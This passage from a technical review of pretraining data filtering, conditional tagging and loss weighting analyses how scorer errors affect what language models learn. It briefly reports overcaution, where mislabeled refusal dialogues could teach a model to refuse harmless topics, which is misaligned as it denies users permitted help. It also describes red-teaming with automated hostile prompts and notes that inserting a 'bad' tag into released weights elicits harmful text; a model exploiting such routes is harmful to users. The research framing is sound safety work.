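Random sampling keeps some of the documents that the scorer flags as unwanted, so it loses fewer good documents to false alarms but also lets in some that were correctly flagged. This is usually tolerable for spam, but for weapons instructions it means deliberately letting in more harmful documents than the scorer already misses.

In the example corpus, the scorer catches 18,000 harmful documents. Suppose the developer converts the harm scores into safety scores, and these documents all score two standard deviations below the mean. Sampling a tenth of the corpus at τ = 2 would let in about 600 of them, while a hard cutoff would exclude them all.

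Duplicates increase the risk. Suppose a dangerous page appears on 100 websites, and every copy has a safety score of 0.5. Under GPT-3's rule, each copy has a 2.6% chance of getting into the training data, but the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − (1 − 0.026)^100, or about 93%. Even if every copy had a score of 0, the chance would be 18%. If a single copy is enough to teach the model something dangerous, giving each document a low chance of inclusion offers little protection.

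The developer can avoid this by first applying a hard cutoff for harm, then sampling the accepted documents by quality. Removing duplicates before sampling also helps, although paraphrases of the same instructions may remain.

### Score buckets and repetition

Buckets divide documents into score ranges, and the developer chooses how much of each range to use. Su and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

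1. They ranked all documents with three quality scorers and divided each ranking into 20 buckets of equal size.
2. They gave each document the highest bucket number it received from any of the three, a way of combining scorers that lets in more documents.
3. They took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on 50 billion tokens, 34% of which came from the bucket being tested. They did this for each bucket.
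4. They used the models' average scores on nine tests to group the 20 buckets into five quality levels.

The top level contained only the highest bucket, which held 12.6% of the tokens, while the middle level combined six buckets and held 46%. A scoring error that moves a document between two of these six doesn't change how the document is treated. The trial runs can also correct errors that affect a whole bucket. If a scorer consistently overrates a kind of text, and that text fills most of a bucket, the trial should show that the bucket is less useful than its rank suggests. The trial runs can't separate good documents from bad ones within a bucket.

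Developers can then repeat each level at a different rate. In one comparison, Su and colleagues repeated the documents in the top level eight times and used less of the rest. Their model averaged 55.8% on ten tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on a blend with more low-quality text.

Under a scheme like this, a good document with a low score may still enter the corpus once, so the error does less harm than if the document were removed. But scoring a poor document too high does more harm. If 5,000 poor documents reach the top level and the developer repeats that level eight times, they appear 40,000 times in total during training. Taking the highest of three scores adds to this problem, because one mistakenly high score is enough to put a poor document in the top level.

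Buckets also have boundaries, and a document that crosses one can go from being read once to being read eight times. A developer can limit the jump by using more buckets with smaller differences in repetition. For harmful text, the lowest bucket needs a repetition rate of zero, because any higher rate lets documents through.

### How strict a quality filter should be

The experiments on strictness concern general quality and measure benchmark accuracy or loss on ordinary text. None of them tests for dangerous knowledge or harmful behavior, so a developer can't use them to decide how strict a harm filter should be.

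In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested whether stricter filtering always helps. He trained a classifier to recognize text like OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and applied GPT-3's rule to Common Crawl with six values of α from 1 to 8. The most lenient setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest discarded 93%. He started with more raw text for the stricter settings so that every filtered dataset was 40 GB, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each.

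Average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The strictest filter was rarely the best on an individual test. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of text can't explain the decline.

Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimize for it. A classifier trained to recognize pages shared on Reddit may reject good text of other kinds. To check this, he used other classifiers to estimate how much of each dataset resembled books or medical abstracts. The share of book-like text stayed about the same until the filter discarded roughly 60% of documents, then fell sharply, while the share of medical text began to fall earlier. This supports his explanation, but he tested only one quality classifier, and his error bars don't include the variation between training runs. The result also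 shows that strict filtering can be harmful even when the selection rule is random.

FineWeb-Edu's developers compared several score cutoffs and chose 3 as the best compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They trained their scorer on most of a set of 460,000 pages labeled by a large language model. On the remaining pages, the scorer had an F1 of 82% at this cutoff, with the language model's labels treated as correct.

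They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, with and without the educational filter. The filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the model trained without the filter generally had lower perplexity on broad web text and on tweets in African American English. The filtered data also contained less about business, entertainment and travel. So whether a cutoff of 3 is the best compromise depends on which tests a developer cares about.

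Su and colleagues compared cutoffs of 2 and 3 on larger models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The average score over ten tests was 53.2% with both cutoffs. The stricter cutoff of 3 gave higher scores on ARC's harder questions (48.0% against 44.7%), while the cutoff of 2 gave higher scores on HellaSwag (75.4% against 70.7%).

In this comparison, the stricter dataset contained only about 0.2 trillion unique tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion in the looser one. Each model was trained on 0.73 trillion tokens from its dataset, so the model with the stricter cutoff was trained on much of its text several times. Its scores therefore combine the effects of better selection and more repetition, and the comparison can't separate the two.

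### When no filter becomes the best filter

Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models eventually did best without a filter. They applied all five of their filters to the same 670-million-token sample, so a stricter filter left less text and the models trained on it more times. Gao could always take more raw text to replace what a filter removed.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
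| At least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% |
| English text only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these three with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

They trained each model for different lengths of time and looked for the crossing point at which the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than a filtered one. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of reaching a crossing point with the four looser filters, even after training on 100 billion tokens. Larger models reached crossing points after less training.

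DCLM-Baseline was at a clear disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens to train on. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results for sufficiently large and well-trained models. The experiment is still weak evidence about the effect of errors in quality scores, because only DCLM-Baseline uses a quality classifier.

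The extra shuffled pages helped larger models but raised the loss of the smallest one. Random sequences of 10,000 made-up words also raised the smallest model's loss, and they harmed larger models less. With eight times as much shuffled text as original text, a 330-million-parameter model had still not caught up after 100 billion tokens. These results suggest that a large model can tolerate many of the junk pages that a quality filter misses if it trains for long enough.

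The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the amount of raw text. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered sample overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes when it had 2 billion and ten when it had 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, the largest unfiltered sample never overtook RefinedWeb. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to measure this pattern, then extrapolated it to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl.

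Their estimate of 10³⁰ operations comes from two projections, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the text. They approximate training as taking 6 operations per parameter for each token, so the first projection would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes, and the second would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters trained for four. They cite a forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will use 10²⁹ operations, a tenth of that estimate.

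The agreement between the two projections offers limited reassurance, because both depend on the same crossing points, some of which are extrapolated from shorter runs. The full corpus is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. On that sample, the billion-parameter model needed roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations to reach its crossing point, so 10³⁰ is more than a billion times as many. A larger corpus also contains a higher proportion of duplicates, which could change the result. The projection compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so a better filter could remain useful for longer.

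With the computation available today, filtering usually still produces better models. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) trained German language models and found that several passes over a small, high-quality subset consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. Performance was still improving after seven passes. This doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, because a model is unlikely to reach the crossing point in a single pass over loosely filtered text.

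## Tagging documents with wrong labels

Under filtering or sampling, a wrong score leads to a missing document or an extra one. Conditional training keeps every document and puts a tag in front of it, so a developer who tags the example corpus trains on all 1,000,000 documents, including the 49,000 harmless ones that a filter would wrongly drop and all 20,000 harmful ones.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces document tagging to CTRL, a 2019 language model whose developers put a code in front of each document, such as one for the text's source. A user could then get text in the style of a source by starting the prompt with its code. Developers usually know where a document came from, so source labels are rarely wrong, but a harm tag comes from a scorer and can be wrong whenever the scorer is.

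### How conditional training works

1. A scorer gives each document, or each sentence, a score.
2. The developer chooses a cutoff and puts a "good" tag in front of text on the wanted side of it and a "bad" tag in front of the rest. Each tag is a special token that doesn't occur in ordinary text.
3. The model trains on the tagged corpus with the usual next-token loss. If x₁, x₂, … are the sentences of a document and c₁, c₂, … their tags, training maximizes log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).
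4. To generate text, the developer starts the prompt with the "good" tag and sets the probability of the "bad" tag to zero.

In step 3, the model learns what kind of text follows each tag, which the developer uses in step 4. This training does not discourage harmful text. Because the loss covers the tags too, the model also learns to predict the scorer's label from the preceding text.

### What the model learns under each tag

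Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Steerable by Design* that a conditionally trained model's loss is lowest exactly when its probabilities, given the preceding text and the tag, match those in the training data. An ideal model therefore reproduces the mix of text that carried the tag, including text the scorer mislabeled. Similarly, if a tenth of the training pictures labeled "dog" showed cats, an ideal image generator would draw a cat for one in ten requests for a dog.

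Let q be the share of harmful documents in the corpus, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The harmful share of the text under each tag is:

- "good" tag: g = q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]
- "bad" tag: b = qr / [qr + (1 − q)f]

What the model learns under the "good" tag is a mixture:

P(text | good) = g × P(text | missed documents) + (1 − g) × P(text | accepted harmless documents)

The share g is the same as the harmful share that remains after filtering, and b is the scorer's precision. For the example corpus, the formulas give:

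| Scorer | Harmful share under "good" | Harmful share under "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 5% | 0.21% | 27% |
| Recall 50%, false-alarm rate 5% | 1.06% | 17% |
| Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 10% | 0.23% | 15.5% |
| Tags assigned at random | 2% | 2% |

Harmful documents that the labeling misses get the "good" tag. When recall falls from 90% to 50%, the harmful share under this tag rises fivefold. False alarms mainly affect the "bad" tag by adding harmless documents to it, and doubling them hardly changes the harmful share under the "good" tag. Missed documents are the more serious error because the developer generates text only with the "good" tag. Most documents tagged "bad" are harmless, but this matters little as long as the false alarms are random.

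The proof by Castillo and colleagues also shows that using a tag lowers the model's loss by exactly the amount of information the tag adds to the preceding text. In the example corpus, before the model has read any of a document, the tag removes 46% of the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the document is harmful. It removes only 16% if recall is 50%, and 34% if there are twice as many false alarms. The model therefore benefits less from using a tag with many random errors.

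Systematic errors are different because they carry information about the text, so training pushes the model to learn them. In the earlier case where all 49,000 false alarms fall on one topic with 98,000 documents, that topic makes up 9.8% of the corpus, but only 5.3% of the text under the "good" tag and 73% of the text under the "bad" tag. The model can still learn the topic's facts from all 98,000 documents, but it will write about the topic about half as often when the developer asks for "good" text.

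In some groups of text, the harmful share can be higher among documents tagged "good" than in the group as a whole. This happens when the scorer's recall on harmful documents is lower than its false-alarm rate. Suppose a scorer catches 10% of the harmful posts in some dialect, because they use slang it doesn't recognize, and wrongly rejects 40% of the harmless ones. If 2% of all posts in the dialect are harmful, about 3% of those tagged "good" are.

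### When the prompt leads toward harmful text

These shares are averages over the whole corpus, but people usually give a model a prompt, and some prompts lead to harmful text far more often than others. Castillo and colleagues explain that a model without tags has to infer what kind of document it is continuing from the preceding text, so whoever writes the prompt controls that inference. A tag gives the model this information as a separate input, so the prompt no longer determines it.

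A tag that is sometimes wrong leaves part of the decision to the prompt. If the scorer's error rates are the same for all prompts, an ideal model follows this rule:

harmful : harmless after the "good" tag = (1 − r)/(1 − f) × (harmful : harmless for the same prompt in the corpus)

For the scorer in the example corpus, the factor is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.

| Share of harmful continuations in the corpus | After the "good" tag, recall 90% | After the "good" tag, recall 50% |
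|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.21% | 1.06% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 90% | 49% | 83% |

A "good" tag that looks nearly perfect on average can fail about half the time on a prompt that strongly invites harm. This happens when about half of the training documents that begin like the prompt and carry the tag are harmful ones that the scorer missed, because an ideal model reproduces that proportion.

An ideal model trained on the filtered corpus would show the same percentages, because the accepted documents are the same. But the filtered model was trained on 2,000 harmful documents and the tagged model on 20,000, so the tagged model's harmful text is probably more competent. Someone who can insert the "bad" tag also gets harmful text 27% of the time, compared with 2% from a model trained without tags. A company can block the tag if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has released the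 model's weights.

This makes tagging a poor choice for weapons instructions. It suits insults and slurs better, because a model must be trained on some examples to recognize them.

### The first full comparison of tagging and filtering

Korbak and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that tagging works. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using either standard pretraining, tags, filtering or one of three other methods. They repeated the comparison for three kinds of unwanted text:

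- **Toxicity:** a classifier called Detoxify, trained on online comments, scored each sentence in 1.95 million documents from the Pile.
- **Personal data:** a detector called Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names in each sentence of a similar sample.
- **Badly formatted code:** a checker counted violations of Python's official style guide in each line of 1.5 million Python files.

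Putting a tag in front of every sentence or line worked substantially better than using one tag per document. This makes sense even with a perfect document scorer. If a discussion of 40 sentences contains two insults, its average score may still be good, and a single tag would then teach the model that insults follow the "good" tag.

After standard pretraining, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 over 4,096 samples. With tags, the average was 0.0011, about 13 times lower, although the same classifier assigned the tags and scored the samples. Toxicity scores were still falling at the end of training under both methods, tagging and filtering.

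Korbak and colleagues estimated each model's general ability roughly, by measuring how far its predictions differed from those of GPT-3. Tagging gave the best trade-off between clean text and general ability for toxicity, and no method beat it on both measures for the other two tasks. Tagged models scored slightly higher than standard ones on LAMBADA. On a test of writing working Python programs, however, tagging did worse than standard pretraining, and filtering matched or outperformed it.

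Filtering was the strongest alternative to tagging. It ranked first or second on every task and produced cleaner code than tagging, while the methods that weight text by its score reduced unwanted text only slightly. But on the personal data and code tasks, filtering reduced the model's general ability more than any other method.

False alarms may explain part of this loss. Scrubadub's detector counts any name of a person, place or organization as personal data, so it flags a sentence about Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo. The filter dropped documents that averaged more than about one detection per 3,500 characters, which probably removed a lot of history and news. Tagging kept these documents, so the model could still learn from them. The study didn't test this explanation. The filtered models also repeated the remaining text to reach the same number of training tokens, which may also have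 contributed to the loss.

### Very low cutoffs, and what they do to errors

A sentence got the "good" tag for toxicity only if Detoxify gave it a toxicity probability of at most 0.00056. The average for the standard model's samples was 25 times that. Presumably, many sentences that no reader would call toxic got the "bad" tag. For personal data and code, a single detection was enough for a "bad" tag.

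These choices fit the derivation, because a low cutoff produces many false alarms but few misses, and tagging keeps the falsely flagged text in the training data. The filter used slightly looser cutoffs, such as an average toxicity of 0.00078 for a whole document.

Korbak and colleagues trained models at several cutoffs for both methods and chose among them by comparing sample toxicity with divergence from GPT-3. Changing the cutoff is the closest the study comes to varying label quality, since they did not deliberately flip any labels. But each change lowers one kind of error and raises the other, so the results can't show the effect of either kind alone.

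They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and barely changed the amount of unwanted text. Their explanation is that GPT-3's text has no tags, so it is unlike the training data of a model trained only on tagged sentences.

These untagged sentences also affect how the model generates text. For toxicity and personal data, the developers gave the "good" tag once at the start and blocked both tags after that. An ideal model would treat every later sentence as one of the untagged 1%, which could be good or bad. The first tag would then influence later sentences only through the text already generated. The low toxicity of the samples suggests that this influence was enough for short texts of up to 128 tokens.

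### How the tags held up against hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues tested the prompt problem. They had another language model write prompts likely to cause offensive replies, measured how well each prompt worked, and used the most effective ones as examples for the next round. They always put the "good" tag before the prompt and blocked the "bad" tag.

After ten rounds, the tagged models scored up to ten times lower than the standard models on toxicity and personal data. The most effective toxic prompt led to replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the tagged one. However, the scores kept rising from round to round, with no sign of leveling off.

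The worst prompt found for the tagged model elicited more personal data than the worst one found for the standard model, with 0.058 detections per character compared with 0.036. The tagged model's prompt was a list of five email addresses. Almost any text that begins with five email addresses continues with a sixth, so the prompt conflicted with the "good" tag, and the model's output followed the prompt. Labeling errors may have contributed, but so may the model's general tendency to continue a list, and the experiment can't separate the two.

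When the tags enter training also matters. A model that had tags throughout pretraining reached a personal-data score of 0.0013. The best models that received feedback only in the second half of training reached 0.0018, and those that received it only near the end, 0.0023. Corrected tags are therefore unlikely to undo all the effects of a serious labeling error discovered late in training.

### Leaving doubtful text untagged

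A developer can also leave the documents near the cutoff untagged, an option that filtering doesn't offer.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used this design on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, at about the same time as Korbak and colleagues. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They added a sentence stating that the text was toxic to a random 90% of the samples scoring at least 0.5, and a sentence stating that it was not toxic to a random 90% of those scoring below 0.1. The remaining samples, about 65% of the total, had no tag.

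Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that 33,000 accepted documents score just below the cutoff and contain 1,800 of the 2,000 missed harmful documents. If the developer leaves these 33,000 untagged, the "good" tag covers the remaining 900,000 accepted documents, of which 200 are harmful. The harmful share under that tag drops from 0.21% to 0.02%, and the model still trains on every document.

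Prabhumoye and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts and measured the probability that at least one was toxic. Averaged over four models, tagging reduced this probability by 61%, to 0.14. Filtering out the samples that scored 0.5 or more reduced it by 17%.

The comparison favors tagging because the two methods used different cutoffs. The "good" tag marked text scoring below 0.1, while the filter kept everything below 0.5. A filter with a cutoff of 0.1 would have produced a cleaner model, though it would also have removed about 65% of the samples. Tagging has the advantage of letting a developer define "good" strictly without losing that text, but the experiment doesn't show that tagging is better than filtering at the same cutoff.

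The tagged models also scored 1.3% higher than the baseline on detecting offensive and biased text. A user who leaves the "non-toxic" sentence out of the prompt loses most of the reduction in toxicity.

Google also tagged only part of the pretraining data for its language model PaLM 2. According to Korbak and colleagues, this gave good results for toxicity, but *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google did not report the toxicity cutoff or the size of the text units it scored. PaLM 2 therefore offers little guidance on how accurate the tags need to be.

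### A warning tag inside harmful text

Maini and colleagues use a single tag to mark potentially unsafe content. They insert it at random positions in text that their scorers flag, up to 5% of the text's length. They never insert it in other text, so its absence serves as the "good" tag.

They score text with both a language model and the small embedding classifier, and use the higher harm score to decide what to flag. This reduces misses but adds false alarms. If each scorer had 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on the example corpus, and their errors were independent, the combination would have 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. The harmful share of untagged text would fall from 0.21% to about 0.02%, and the harmful share of tagged text would fall from 27% to 17%. Real scorers make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

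False alarms do more harm here than in the two-tag method because the model uses the warning tag during generation. The procedure, called Safe Beam Search, keeps several candidate continuations at each step. For each candidate, it checks how likely the model is to produce the warning tag next. It then discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

Near the start of a passage, an ideal model predicts the tag with a probability of about 0.05 times the share of similar text that the scorers flag. If false alarms are random and affect 5% of harmless text, they raise every harmless candidate's tag probability by 0.25 percentage points, which doesn't change the candidates' ranking. But if the scorers wrongly flag half the pages on one topic, candidates about that topic have a tag probability of about 2.5%, and the search will tend to discard them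 even when every alternative is harmless.

The tag was one part of a larger method. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often attacks succeeded after safety training and further training on math problems:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of mildly harmful text | 33.6% |
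| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the warning tag | about 8% |

Scoring errors affect the added texts as well as the tags. Maini and colleagues turned web pages with a harm score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. If a scorer gave a 4 to a harmless page, such as the article about motorized sunglasses, the model would train on a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to discuss sunglasses.

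They tested for this kind of overcaution with 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They conclude in one place that their method doesn't seem to make the model less helpful, and in another that it makes the model modestly less helpful. The test might also miss refusals caused by odd false alarms like the sunglasses article, because all the requests were about sensitive subjects.

Inserting the tag at 5% of positions worked better than inserting it at 3% or 10%. Adding it only during later instruction training left the attack success rate at about 30%, but that model had standard pretraining, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten texts and refusals as well. Neither comparison varied how often the tags were wrong.

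### Hundreds of tags in a separate channel

Castillo and colleagues extend tagging from two classes to hundreds. Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They started with 65,536 features of an existing model, had GPT-5.6 Luna discard the unclear ones, and grouped 7,208 of the rest into 844 labels.

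Mancelle-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, receives the labels through a separate encoder that the text can't alter. For each segment of about 256 tokens, the encoder gets a random number of the labels that apply most strongly and some that don't apply. The model therefore trains on incomplete descriptions, which should make it less dependent on any single label.

These labels can also be wrong. Castillo and colleagues checked 150 features by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna's judgment of feature quality in about 80% of cases. A label also counts as present if any of its features responds anywhere in the segment, and one label has 176 features. This probably adds false alarms, as with long documents under a harm filter. Supplying only the strongest labels probably removes many of these false alarms.

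To make the model rely on the labels, the researchers made the preceding text misleading at some points. They cut documents at 15% of segment boundaries and joined each beginning to the continuation of a different document. The labels still described the continuation correctly, so they were a better guide to it than the preceding text. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, this increased the effect of the labels by 12% at the strongest setting without making the text less fluent.

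They then asked Mancelle-3B to bring particular concepts into its answers, and had an automated attacker add text to the prompt to suppress them. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original concept score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which received the concept as an instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. Another model of similar size, which the researchers had fine-tuned to follow such instructions, is a fairer comparison, and it kept 85%. Against a stronger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, that model lost the concept in 21 of 47 cases, while Mancelle-3B lost it in 2 of 37.

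These results suggest that pretraining with labels can prevent a prompt from overriding them. They don't show that the separate channel is better than ordinary tags in the text, because none of the comparison models had labels during pretraining. The concepts tested were also harmless, such as rental services and mortgages. If a scorer missed many harmful documents, a separate channel would deliver their wrong "good" labels as reliably as correct ones.

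### What happens when a model can't trust its tags

None of these studies deliberately flipped tags. Rathi and Radford did flip the labels of a medical filter, but their result doesn't apply directly to tags, because flipping a filter's label adds or removes training text, while flipping a tag leaves the text in place.

The mixture formulas predict that flipping a random 10% of the tags in the example corpus would lower recall to 82% and raise the false-alarm rate to 14%. The harmful share would double to 0.43% under the "good" tag and fall from 27% to 11% under the "bad" tag. A real model could do better if it treats a few harmful texts under the "good" tag as exceptions, or worse if it stops using the tag. An experimenter would have to flip the tags of harmful and harmless documents in separate runs to find out which error is responsible.

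One result from Castillo and colleagues hints that models learn to discount unreliable labels. Mancelle-3B normally predicts its own labels for the next segment, and these predictions are often wrong. It answered 35% of MMLU questions correctly with its own labels and 38% with labels computed from the correct answers, even though the computed labels leak the answer. An older version, which had not been fine-tuned on self-predicted labels, reached 92% with the computed labels, so it evidently relied on them much more. The two versions may differ in other ways, and the researchers don't present this as a test of label errors.

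*Noise Your Prompt* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. The method adds noise to some prompts during training so that the model doesn't depend on them too heavily, then uses clean prompts for generation. The analogy with wrong tags is loose, because a noisy prompt contains less information, while a wrong "good" tag looks exactly like a correct one. A model can learn that "good" tags are unreliable in general, but it can recognize a particular wrong tag only from the text around it.

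## Weighting and penalizing text by its score

Unlike tagging, weighting and penalizing change the training loss. A penalty goes further than a low weight because it trains the model to make poorly scored text less likely.

### Three objectives

Korbak and colleagues tested two weighting methods and one penalty, all applied to single sentences or lines. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the i-th sentence of a document, R(xᵢ) is its score (higher is better), t is a token, and π is the model's probability for a sentence or token given all the earlier text. Training maximizes each formula.

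**Reward-weighted regression (RWR)** multiplies each sentence's usual training term by an exponential function of its score:

Σᵢ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) × log π(xᵢ)

As before, a smaller β (always positive) makes the weights more unequal.

**Advantage-weighted regression (AWR)** weights each token by how far the sentence's score exceeds a prediction:

α × Σᵢ Σₜ exp([R(xᵢ) − V(t)]/β) × log π(t) − (1 − α) × Σᵢ Σₜ [V(t) − R(xᵢ)]²

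The inner sums run over the tokens of sentence xᵢ. V(t) is a prediction of the sentence's score from the text so far, made by an extra output layer on the language model. The second half of the formula trains this prediction, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two halves.

**Unlikelihood training** treats sentences above a cutoff c normally and penalizes the rest:

Σ log π(xᵢ), over sentences with R(xᵢ) > c, + λ × Σ Σₜ log(1 − π(t)), over the other sentences

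The second term grows as the model assigns less probability to the tokens of a rejected sentence. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The weighting methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives the exponential weight as an approximate solution to the problem of maximizing reward while staying within a fixed distance of the behavior in the data. That distance determines β. For text, this means an ideal RWR model generates a sentence with a probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its weight.

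### How weighting amplifies a scoring error

Suppose a sentence deserves the score R, but the scorer gives it R + e. Its weight becomes:

exp((R + e)/β) = exp(R/β) × exp(e/β)

An error of e in the score multiplies the weight by exp(e/β), whatever the correct score was. An error of 0.3 multiplies it by 1.35 at β = 1 and by 20 at β = 0.1. If a type of spam makes up 1% of the likely continuations of a prompt, and the scorer overrates it by 0.3, an ideal model at β = 0.1 generates it 17% of the time.

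A few overrated texts can then dominate a training batch, the group of texts behind each update of the model. The effective sample size measures this. For weights w, it is:

(Σw)² / Σw²

This is the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally stable average. Take a batch of 100 equally good texts, five of which the scorer overrates by 0.3:

| β | Weight of an overrated text, relative to the others | Share of total weight on the five | Effective sample size |
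|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 7% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 13% | 89 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 51% | 18 |

At β = 0.1, the model learns more from the five mislabeled texts than from the other 95 combined. A single text overrated by 0.5 would be worse, because it would carry 60% of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to below 3.

Random errors don't cancel out either. At β = 0.1, overrating a text by 0.3 adds 19 times its proper weight, while underrating it by 0.3 removes only 95% of that weight. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective size of a large batch is exp(−σ²/β²) times its real size. For σ = 0.3, that is 91% of the real size at β = 1 and 37% at β = 0.3.

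The same factor appears when a developer samples documents in proportion to exp(score/τ), as do Wettig and colleagues and *CritiQ* (2025), a method for learning quality criteria from human preferences. Sampling without replacement limits the damage because an overrated document can enter the corpus only once, whereas a loss weight doesn't cap a document's influence in this way.

AWR should remove some systematic errors. If a scorer underrates all text in one dialect, the prediction V can fall after a few words of that dialect. R and V then contain the same error, and subtracting V from R cancels it. But the subtraction also removes correct information. On a page that is insulting from start to finish, V falls after the first insults, so later ones get nearly normal weight. This is less of a problem in reinforcement learning, because the program can't choose its situation and only has to pick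 the best action in it.

### What a penalty does to good text

A wrong label can do more harm in unlikelihood training than in filtering, tagging or weighting. If a good article is mislabeled as bad, those methods at worst keep the model from learning from it. Unlikelihood training teaches the model not to write what the article says, including its grammar and facts.

A phrase with only one normal ending shows the effect. The word "of" nearly always follows "in spite". Suppose a share s of the sentences containing this phrase falls below the cutoff. If p is the model's probability for "of", training maximizes:

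(1 − s) × log p + λ × s × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p = (1 − s)/(1 − s + λs), which is 1 − s if λ = 1. In that case, if the scorer rejects 30% of these sentences, an ideal model gives "of" a probability of only 70%. Filtering out the rejected sentences instead would keep the probability near 100%, because every remaining sentence has the same ending. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises the penalized model's probability to 99.6%, but also weakens the penalty on real insults.

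Correct labels also cause some of this damage, because insults contain ordinary phrases too. False alarms add to it, and with the scorer for the example corpus, 73% of the penalized documents would be harmless.

### Results by task in the 2023 experiments

In the experiments by Korbak and colleagues, RWR and AWR reduced unwanted text only slightly compared with standard pretraining and tended to lower general ability. The results of unlikelihood training depended heavily on the task:

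- **Toxicity:** it reduced toxic text substantially and resisted hostile prompts better than any other method. The most effective prompt led to an average toxicity of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But the model did very badly on LAMBADA, the last-word test.
- **Personal data:** it reduced personal data only slightly and was the least robust method against hostile prompts. Its LAMBADA accuracy matched that of standard pretraining.
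- **Code:** it reduced style violations only slightly and had the lowest scores on writing working programs, even though the researchers set λ to 0.01 for this task and 1 for the others.

The cutoff may explain the damage on the toxicity task. The penalty applied to any sentence with a toxicity probability of about 0.00078 or more, which probably included a lot of harmless text. However, the personal-data penalty applied to every sentence with a detected name, and LAMBADA accuracy didn't fall. According to the formula for p, the most common word remains the model's first choice until the penalty covers about half of its occurrences, so accuracy could stay the same on one task and drop sharply on another where the penalty covers more text.

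The researchers also trained the toxicity and personal-data models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The average scores were:

| Pretraining method | Toxicity | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tagging | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining at all scored 53.4, so the RWR model for toxicity had gained little from pretraining.

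The settings suggest reasons for these results that have little to do with weighting itself, although Korbak and colleagues don't propose them. For toxicity, R is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, so it lies between −1 and 0. With β = 1, RWR's weights therefore range only from 0.37 to 1. Even with perfect scores, an ideal model would make a toxic sentence at most 2.7 times less likely in a given context, whereas tagging lowered average toxicity about 13-fold.

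The range was even narrower for personal data, where the score R is minus the number of detections per character. A 100-character sentence with one detected name scores −0.01. With the RWR setting of β = 10, its weight is 0.999, so if the code applied the published formula directly, RWR was almost the same as standard pretraining.

Batch size may also explain the low GLUE scores of RWR and AWR. On the toxicity task, these two methods used batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for the other methods, so they made one-sixteenth as many updates over the same amount of text. On the personal-data task, every method used batches of 64, and RWR and AWR came much closer to the standard model on GLUE. This fits the idea that too few updates, rather than the weights, caused the low scores.

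So the experiments are weak evidence against weighting in general, and even weaker evidence about how scoring errors affect it. With weights this close together, neither an error of 0.3 nor a correct score can make much difference. A smaller β would not necessarily be better, because Korbak and colleagues selected β by comparing unwanted text and divergence from GPT-3, and smaller values may have done worse.

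### Newer experiments with penalties

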